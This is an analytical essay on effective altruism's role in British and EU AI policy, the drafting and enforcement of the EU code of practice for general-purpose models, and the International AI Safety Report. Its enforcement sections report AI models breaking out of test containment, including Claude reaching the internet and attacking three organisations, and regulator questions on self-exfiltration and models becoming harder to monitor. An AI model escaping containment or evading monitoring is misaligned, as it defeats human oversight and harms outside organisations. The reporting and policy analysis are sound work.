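Criticism of EA's place in government began in Britain at about the same time as in the United States. In September 2023, Politico ran a story about how Silicon Valley "doomers" were shaping Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. In late October, just before Sunak's AI Safety Summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published an investigation of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became AISI. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* brought the findings to a wider readership. Politico's report on Open Philanthropy's fellows in Washington also appeared in October. All of this coverage came before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

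Two of the people named had EA ties. Paul Christiano, whose later appointment in the United States caused trouble, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to his employer, OpenAI. He was also living with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy had disclosed this on its page about the grant, where The Citizens found it. Karnofsky had since become an adviser to Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which the British government had just taken on as a partner. Christiano also sat on the board of Ought, a non-profit that had received $5 million from Bankman-Fried's fund.

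The other was David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher. The Citizens listed five grants to him from EA-linked funders, totalling about $2.3 million. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money. This is misleading, because the largest grant paid for his research group at Cambridge, but research funding still ties him to those funders.

Much of the investigation had nothing to do with EA. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, came under suspicion because the founders of DeepMind had invested in his company. The complaint about Yoshua Bengio was that Google had given millions of dollars to his institute in Montreal. The Citizens thought that big technology companies and effective altruists were both shifting attention from biased algorithms, election disinformation and monopoly to a distant apocalypse. Byline Times understood the movement only loosely,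 describing it as centred on "earning to give". Its readers would have come away thinking of EA as a branch of the technology industry.

The ministry did not answer questions about conflicts of interest. The summit went ahead, the taskforce became a permanent institute, and in 2024 the same ministry partnered with Open Philanthropy on research grants. Officials almost certainly knew whom they were dealing with. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that British policymakers have often consulted, began inside Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

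In Britain, people noticed EA and the government tolerated it. That tolerance may reflect the critics' limited influence as much as the government's own views. The Citizens and Byline Times are small organisations, and political parties do not seem to have used their complaint against each other. Ministers might have been less relaxed if the leader of the opposition had raised it.

### Brussels

The EU had an earlier warning in late November 2022, about two weeks after FTX went bankrupt, when Politico profiled the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works against threats to human survival. According to a summary by the Armenian news site NEWS.am, FLI had opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team of three and had already influenced some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act. The article described two problems for the group. Its best-known donor, Elon Musk, was firing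 much of Twitter's staff, and FLI had links to effective altruism. Nick Bostrom was one of its advisers.

Neither problem seems to have done FLI much harm. Some people worried that it would distract lawmakers from more pressing issues, but most agreed that it had been effective. Kai Zenner, who advised a centre-right member of the European Parliament on the AI Act, called its staff "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise, though he also found them a bit too worried at times. Google and Microsoft had lost some of their arguments with FLI. FLI also appealed to European fears that the United States and China would dominate the technology, an argument that lobbyists could not use in the US Senate.

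This case is limited evidence because FLI had built its reputation in Brussels over the eighteen months before FTX collapsed, and Zenner was judging people he had already worked with. A group with the same ties that arrived in 2023 might have been received less warmly.

In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had EA links. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi wrote that the officials' focus on catastrophe was gaining influence and could affect how the EU regulates AI companies. He contrasted EA with an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights.

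The unit is small enough for a few people to matter. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that, according to commissioner Henna Virkkunen's figures to parliament, the office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work on safety, most of them with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. "Many" of forty could be ten people or thirty. "Links" is even vaguer, since it could mean a salary from an EA organisation or membership of a student reading group ten years ago. The unit's head, Matthieu Delescluse, doesn't fit the picture of a movement insider very well. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, noted that he had worked in digital policy for two decades, which is longer than EA has existed.

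Bertuzzi's article about EA came eight months after the code of practice and appeared in MLex, a subscription service for lawyers and companies that follow regulators closely. Specialists may well have known about these ties during the drafting, but the wider public had little chance to. The readers who learned of them in 2026 had the most to gain from using them. As the Commission begins to enforce the rules, a company facing a fine could question the neutrality of the officials behind it.

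A 2024 paper from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, also suggests that EA ties mattered less in Brussels than in Washington. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* urged the Commission to recruit as the British and American institutes had done. It cited the American institute's appointment of Christiano as a success, even though some American staff had reportedly objected. CFG is not a neutral judge of who should staff a safety institute, but it evidently did not expect his name to put off its readers in the Commission.

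The AI Act also has a scientific panel of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by FLI). Ó hÉigeartaigh has a clear tie to EA through employment, since he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before he helped to set up a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Moës used to lead The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. That job is not in itself a tie to EA, and neither is a job at CFG or at SaferAI, a French group that works on risk management, because many people worry about catastrophic AI risk without any connection to EA.

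The American campaign of September 2026 did not visibly change the Commission's position. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a Politico report that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security, even though Trump had called the existential risk a "hoax". The EU had backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Virkkunen's critics at home said the Commission was enforcing the AI Act too slowly and with too few resources. She gave her staff figures in response to a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of a conservative group. He asked whether the EU had enough technical capacity to enforce its rules on the most advanced models, not who had paid for the experts, as an American conservative might have.

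The conclusion for Brussels is therefore similar to the one for Britain, except in timing. People noticed and tolerated FLI's ties from the start. The Commission's own staff probably had ties too, but few people noticed them until 2026, and it is too early to know whether companies or politicians will go on tolerating them.

### Asia

EA has some ties to Asia, so it would be a mistake to assume that it was unknown there. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, was a policy affiliate of GovAI while it was still part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and he spoke at an EA conference in San Francisco in 2019. Anyone who reads English can find this out, but it is much harder to learn whether Chinese officials have done so and whether they would care. The state controls the Chinese press, so a lack of hostile articles would be weak evidence that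 officials do not mind.

Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore have freer or at least more varied media, and the collapse of FTX and the crisis at OpenAI were news everywhere. A reader in Seoul could easily have seen EA given as an explanation for the OpenAI crisis. Whether anyone has gone further and used the label against the staff of a Korean institute is an open question. EA's salience in these countries is best treated as unknown rather than low until someone surveys officials there or goes through the local-language press.

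### What the critics objected to

The fullest European criticism comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation in Berlin and Zurich that investigates the effects of automated systems. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) agrees that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks, but objects to relying on expected value calculations. It argues that once these calculations include all future generations, any harm to people alive today, even a violation of their rights, becomes negligible by comparison. It also objects that the probabilities are experts' guesses about something that has never happened, but are used as if they were known, like the odds of a coin toss.

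Loi and colleagues also argue that this method favours dangers with short and simple causes. They describe a longer route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries then cannot deal with a threat to their existence. They think this is about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and that longtermists neglect it. They admit that showing how much such biases matter would take empirical research.

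This is a good argument against letting longtermism set a regulator's priorities, but a weaker one against AI safety, because someone who thinks AI might kill people now alive can want safety tests without giving any weight to people not yet born. They also claim that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". That is hard to reconcile with SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk that some of the largest AI companies worked hard to defeat.

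Their examples of EA's political reach include an American one, a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy that in 2022 placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. They also cite Politico's reporting on EA money and staff. These examples show that European campaigners were following the American controversy closely. The people who write position papers on AI in Berlin knew a good deal about EA, even if the public there may not have.

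American officials in 2026 had a different complaint, that EA threatened national strength and the AI industry. Forlini quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". The administration feared that safety rules would let China catch up and hurt a stock market that depended heavily on AI.

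The two sets of critics contradict each other about whose side EA is on. Loi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that EA and longtermism had attracted powerful supporters because they fitted well with Silicon Valley's ambitions and with allied political activity, "especially from the current US administration". Twelve months later, that administration was treating EA as an enemy. The criticism that EA is too friendly to the industry also comes from outside Europe. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) objects to the movement's ties to AI companies and its willingness to let AI inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead.

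The practical difference for safety researchers is what the critics want done. AlgorithmWatch calls for assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights, democratic control over the companies, and also firm safeguards against future risks. A commissioner who accepted all of this might move staff from the AI Office's safety unit to work on discrimination, and safety researchers would lose some influence over priorities. But the companies would still face a regulator, whereas an American legislator persuaded by Hegseth would see little reason to have one.

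## What did safety researchers achieve in the EU code of practice?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding but gives AI companies little detail on how to comply. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their hardware secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that began with money from Open Philanthropy, points out that it is unclear what assessing and mitigating a systemic risk means in practice. Legislators left that to a code of practice, which experts could write in more detail.

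The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. According to CSET, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were in this category. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

The code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the Act, and a company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it complies. CSET describes the advantage of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory obeys the Act. Under the final text, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so signing simplifies dealings with the regulator but gives no immunity. Even so, the code's drafters were proposing what a binding law means, which few outside advisers get to do.

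### Who wrote the safety chapter

The AI Office invited anyone with relevant expertise to take part, and nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session in September 2024. Independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and finished on 10 July. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk, and nine people in three working groups led the work on it.

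| Working group | Name | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (chair) | AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna |
| | Marta Ziosi | AI governance researcher at Oxford |
| | Alexander Zacherl | Designer who had worked at DeepMind and Britain's AISI |
| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Computer scientist in Montreal, winner of the Turing Award |
| | Daniel Privitera | Founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank on AI |
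| | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Cambridge doctoral researcher, former British government adviser who helped set up AISI |
| Company governance | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Former Dutch member of the European Parliament, based at Stanford |
| | Anka Reuel | Doctoral researcher in computer science at Stanford |
| | Markus Anderljung | Head of policy and research at GovAI |

Anderljung has the clearest EA tie, through GovAI's origins and funding. Bengio's tie is weaker. Open Philanthropy gave his institute $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, when he was already one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Schaake is best known as a critic of the power of technology companies, and Samwald came from medical AI. The group shared an interest in severe risks from advanced AI, but it was not an EA committee.

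Safety researchers had about as much access as they could have hoped for, since several of them drafted the code. Their freedom was limited, though, because hundreds of organisations commented on each version, the companies had their own meetings with the chairs, and the Commission and the member states had to approve the final text.

### What a signatory promises to do

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the safety chapter as ten commitments. Under these, a company planning to release a model much better at biology than its last one starts its safety work long before the release.

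The company first needs a written safety and security framework that describes how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each main risk, the framework must define measurable tiers of capability. A tier might be the point at which a model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require, estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next one, and names who is responsible. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it.

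Next it identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably oversee or correct a model
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation of people

It must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could come about.

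The company then analyses these risks, mainly by testing the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, but also by searching the literature and interviewing experts. The drafters' examples of methods come directly from safety research. One is the "human uplift study", which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Another is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait so that they can study it. Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

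The company then compares the results with the risk tiers it defined in advance, adds a safety margin for errors in its tests, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The safeguards might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users at first.

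Companies choose their own tiers, which is the weak point. CSET thinks that setting the tiers in advance at least stops a company from relaxing its standards when a release date is near. This is only partly true, because a company can still update its framework, though it must log and explain each change.

By the time the company releases a model, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies releasing it. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check whether the company has interpreted the results fairly. The company should also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. It usually updates the report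 every six months for its most capable models.

The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to another computer. It has ten days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

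Other commitments cover the company's internal organisation. A board committee or similar body should oversee the risks, and an executive who does not also run research or products should monitor them. Companies must not retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The Commission still takes this part of the code seriously. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, gives a long legal analysis of how to interpret the commitment on responsibility for risk, with a checklist for companies.

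CSET judged that the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing in 2025, but was less positive about its public transparency requirements. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

### Where the ideas came from

Much of this was already familiar in the safety field. In July 2023 Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which he wrote with co-authors who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper proposed that developers assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. All four ideas are in the code. The code's capability tiers resemble those in the "responsible scaling policy" that Anthropic published in September 2023, after METR had worked on the idea.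 At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write similar policies.

Legislators had already listed several of these dangers in recital 110 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, so the drafters deserve only part of the credit. The recital covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The drafters turned this list into a procedure. Safety researchers also had some influence on the Act itself, but that was an earlier campaign with many more participants.

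One provision is easier to trace to its source, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which was published in May 2024 by RAND, a research institute that Open Philanthropy had supported heavily. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND's researchers described 38 ways to attack a developer and proposed five levels of security. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 might withstand the best-equipped governments.

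The drafters adopted this scale. The third draft, of March 2025, required companies to reach at least RAND's level 3 or something equivalent, and to aim higher later. The final text drops the numbered level and has each company define its own "Security Goal" by naming the attackers it wants to keep out, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The company then adopts the security measures in an appendix or explains what it has done instead. The final text cites RAND's report as an example of "relevant guidance" that the company can compare itself with.

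The loss is smaller than it looks, because outside criminals and insiders are roughly the attackers that level 3 is meant to stop. But a regulator can hold a company to a published standard more easily than to a goal the company wrote for itself, and the push toward the higher levels is mostly gone. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This makes sense for the exempted model, but it lets a single open release lower the security duties of every developer whose models are less capable.

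Safety researchers were very successful in shaping the code's text. The final version includes their procedure, their vocabulary and one of their reports. Companies weakened some details, but the chapter follows the structure that people in the field had been proposing for two years.

### What was lost

Other participants did much worse. In spring 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl published an investigation based on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports over 1,000 expressions of interest and nearly 400 approved organisations. The model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. About half of the companies on the reported guest list were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

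The other 350 or so organisations could attend crowded meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves or write comments. A digital rights campaigner at Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, said the only way to react to a speaker was with an emoji. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them.

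The investigators also found that the consultants who helped the AI Office did business with the companies under discussion. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Insiders said, however, that the consultants mainly prepared meetings and summarised comments. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

The most important change was that the third draft made it optional for companies to assess "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which the second draft had included among the systemic risks that every company had to assess. Google and Microsoft had both asked the drafters for this change, in identical wording. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, to express "great concern". The drafters also weakened protections for copyright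 holders, replacing a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a promise to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

The timing and identical wording are good evidence that the companies lobbied for the change together, but not proof that the lobbying caused it. Some drafters may have thought that discrimination depends mostly on how a customer uses a model, and that other parts of the AI Act deal with it better. The final text, published after the investigation, is also somewhat firmer. Companies must now list possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which ones apply. A company can still decide that discrimination does not apply to its model, but it cannot skip hacking or biological weapons.

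The safety researchers' priorities probably survived the same lobbying partly because the leading companies already tested for weapons and hacking risks, so the requirement added less to their work. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that industry pushback on outside evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The choice of chairs may also have helped. Most of the nine worked on advanced AI, and none was there mainly as a specialist in discrimination law. Rights groups could fairly complain that the code reflects what safety researchers and the big companies could agree on.

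These critics did not criticize the safety groups, however. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation does not mention effective altruism, and it quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute as an ally, who complained that the Commission was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". Meta's confidential lobbying paper made an economic argument, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation. Opponents of California's SB 1047 had made the same argument in 2024 and had also brought up EA, but in Brussels the economic argument seems to have been enough.

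### Who signed

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported 27 signatories by mid-September 2025. No major Chinese developer was among them.

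Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and said that the copyright rules clearly went too far. This suggests that safety was not its main objection. xAI must still comply with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but has to show that it does so by means other than the code. Meta, which signed none of the code, must do the same for all three chapters.

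The signatures were useful because training a separate model for Europe is expensive, so if a company tests a model properly for the EU, people elsewhere benefit too. But the 27 signatures were only promises, and until August 2026 the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the underlying rules.

### Staffing the AI Office

Model reports are of little use unless the AI Office can judge the tests in them. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed in December 2024. According to Transformer, recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes. That is decent pay for an academic, but technical staff at a leading AI company can earn more than $1 million. The Commission also hires only EU citizens, takes months to hire them, and is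 under pressure to balance nationalities.

Britain's AISI had about 250 staff at the time, could hire people of almost any nationality, and had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year. So the body with a law to enforce was losing experts to one without any. (Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, whose staff were among those complaining about the delays, but the salaries and budgets do not depend on their opinion.)

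The office did attract some people from the safety field. Its safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI. The office has since filled both senior posts. In Agence Europe, Virkkunen put the safety unit's staff at over 40. A few days before the Commission's new powers began, Stan (2026) gave a slightly lower figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit is small by either count. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people.

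### American pressure and the digital omnibus

The United States government opposed the code while the chairs were still writing it. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that in April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission that the code was too burdensome and pushed for a pause in the AI Act. In November the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules.

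Some Europeans wanted looser rules for their own reasons. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had made competitiveness a priority, and European companies complained that they were not ready to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify and delay parts of the EU's digital laws.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the package delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that other laws already regulate start on 2 August 2028. The package also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

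The delay did not apply to enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which mostly affect American companies. That would be surprising if American pressure was the main cause. The delayed rules affect thousands of European businesses and depend on technical standards that were late, so domestic complaints explain the choice better than tariffs do. Safety researchers were lucky that the part of the Act they cared about most kept to its timetable, while protections against discrimination, a risk the code had already dropped from its mandatory list, were delayed again.

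### What the Commission has done with its powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Google, 3% would be many billions of euros.

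The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI companies before the EU, had found the regulator very cooperative during the previous year. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The safety chapter covers similar topics. A company that does not answer gets a second request and can be fined if it still does not respond.

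The break-ins that summer made the questions more urgent. After the Hugging Face hack in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before raised this possibility in connection with actual incidents.

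OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, asking, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Act's scientific panel, under Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then contributed its own questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

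Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Hardly anyone outside the safety field would have thought to ask about this a few years ago. Under the code, companies are supposed to tell the AI Office about developments that weaken their safeguards, and one of the drafters' examples is a model whose written reasoning becomes harder for people to understand.

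On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced a formal investigation or a fine under these rules.

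### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission could win such a case. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing when their models got out. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned this reading in October.

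The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Samwald and colleagues wrote that companies should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and should continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. But the code only interprets the Act and cannot extend it, so if the exemption covers these incidents, the companies may have broken their commitments under the code without violating the Act.

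The Commission has some arguments on its side, though a court may disagree. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, which Stan describes as the company's flagship, and it is hard to treat every test of a model as pre-market research if customers are already using that model. The Act also requires companies to deal with systemic risks in the models they sell, and a model breaking out of a laboratory is evidence about those risks.

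Many safety researchers think the most dangerous period is before release, when a company uses a new model internally with fewer safeguards and few outsiders know it exists. A law that applies only once customers can buy the model would not cover this period.

Under EU law, companies have a legal duty to manage the risks that safety researchers worry about, and a regulator can now fine them for ignoring it. The closest equivalents in the United States, the California and New York laws, are narrower. But no court has yet tested the EU duty, and no company has been penalised for breaching it. In November, The Future Society, the French safety centre CeSIA and Pour Demain, a think tank that had taken part in the drafting, published an open letter urging EU leaders to use every power in the Act, up to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties rely on what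 companies declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check those declarations.

### Have companies changed what they do?

The best single piece of evidence is Euractiv's report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. Without the Act, OpenAI would have had no duty to notify a European regulator. But Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI published the post before notifying the EU, in which case the public found out as soon as the regulator did.

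Other evidence is less encouraging. The Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, which is much easier than proving that a model is safe. Many gave only sketchy information or none, and in August 2026 the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. It would be optimistic to assume that companies that neglect a public summary are thorough with reports that only officials can read.

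The hacks also suggest that the code had not made testing safe. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it a year earlier, agreeing to plan for insider threats and to report any model that copies itself out of their systems, but neither had kept its agents contained. The incidents might have been worse or more frequent without the code, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

Even where practice has improved, it is difficult to attribute the improvement to the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the drafting began. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one, so a company that now writes a better framework may be responding to that law rather than to the code. Stronger evidence would be a case where a company delayed, restricted or better secured a model because of a risk assessment it would not otherwise have made.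 The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed, and their replies to the AI Office may contain such a case, but the Commission has not published them. The code's visible effects on companies' conduct are small so far, and most of its effect is unknown.

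## Who writes the International AI Safety Report, and does it affect policy?

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what could go wrong and what might help. It deliberately recommends no policies, and it lacks the statutory backing that makes the EU code of practice matter. Safety researchers have done much of the writing, with the support of dozens of governments, including China's.

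### From Bletchley to Delhi

The report's mandate came from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair announced that 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU had agreed to support a review of the science of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. FTX had collapsed a year before the summit, and OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman two weeks after it.

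An interim version came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, before one in Delhi. A yearly schedule proved too slow. Work on the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3. Bengio had to add a note that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he had thought was out of reach.

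According to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the team introduced shorter "Key Updates" for this reason. The first covered new capabilities in October 2025, and the second covered safeguards a month later. The second update also reported that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, though nobody knew how well the frameworks worked.

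Britain also provides the secretariat, which is based in AISI. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government promised to keep providing it until countries agree on a permanent international home. They had not agreed on one by the second edition, which credits nine AISI staff and five from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Bengio is also on the advisory board of AISI, which supplies much of his staff for the report. No separate budget for the report seems to be public.

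### Who decides what goes in

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives its chair, Bengio, the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. He also picks a group of senior advisers. Each participating government, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominates one member of an expert panel, which comments on drafts. If panel members cannot agree, Bengio decides, and anyone who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. Outside reviewers from companies and civil society also comment, and for the second edition the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

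AISI has said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the project. The IPCC gives governments much more control, because their delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This process is slow, but governments can hardly deny the summary afterwards. Bengio's team can publish within months and does not need to weaken its statements to satisfy governments, but no government has committed itself to the report's contents.

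Describing the report as "backed by" 30 countries therefore overstates the governments' support. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach.

The British government slightly overstates the report's independence when it claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Civil servants run the secretariat and government nominees read the drafts, though Bengio can overrule them.

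The panel still gives safety researchers valuable access to government officials. Its members have included Canada's chief science adviser, a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office, which now enforces the AI Act. These officials have to read the drafts closely enough to comment on them, which is more attention than governments give most research.

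### The writers

Sören Mindermann, a machine-learning researcher at Mila, was the scientific lead of the 2025 edition under Bengio, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was the lead writer. Bengio and Privitera were also helping to draft the EU code at about the same time.

The lead writers of the 2026 edition, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, both have EA ties through past jobs. Clare worked for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving by EA's criteria, and was a fellow of the Forethought Foundation, which supported academic research on EA's priorities. Prunkl is a philosopher at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, and used to work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. She has published on AI and human autonomy, which has its own section in the new edition.

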